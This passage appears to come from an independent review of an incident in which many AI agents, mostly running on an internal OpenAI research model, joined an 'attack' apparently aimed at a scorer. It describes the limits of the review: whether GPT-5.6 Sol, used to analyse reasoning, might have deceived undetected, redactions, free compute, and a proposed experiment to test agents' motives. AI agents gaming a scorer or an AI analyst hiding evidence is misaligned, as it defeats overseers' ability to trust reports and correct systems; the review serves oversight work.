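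GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected it. They checked selected passages by hand, which could reveal a false account of a passage but not an important passage that the model had not selected.

Outside readers can check even less. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, so the reviewers had to paraphrase others. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

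The most important missing evidence was experimental. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since locked away, so the reviewers could not rerun it. With access, they could have restarted agents from just before they joined the attack, told some of them exactly how the scorer worked, and counted how many still took part. If most of the agents they told had stayed out, that would have been much better evidence of motive than anything the agents wrote at the time.
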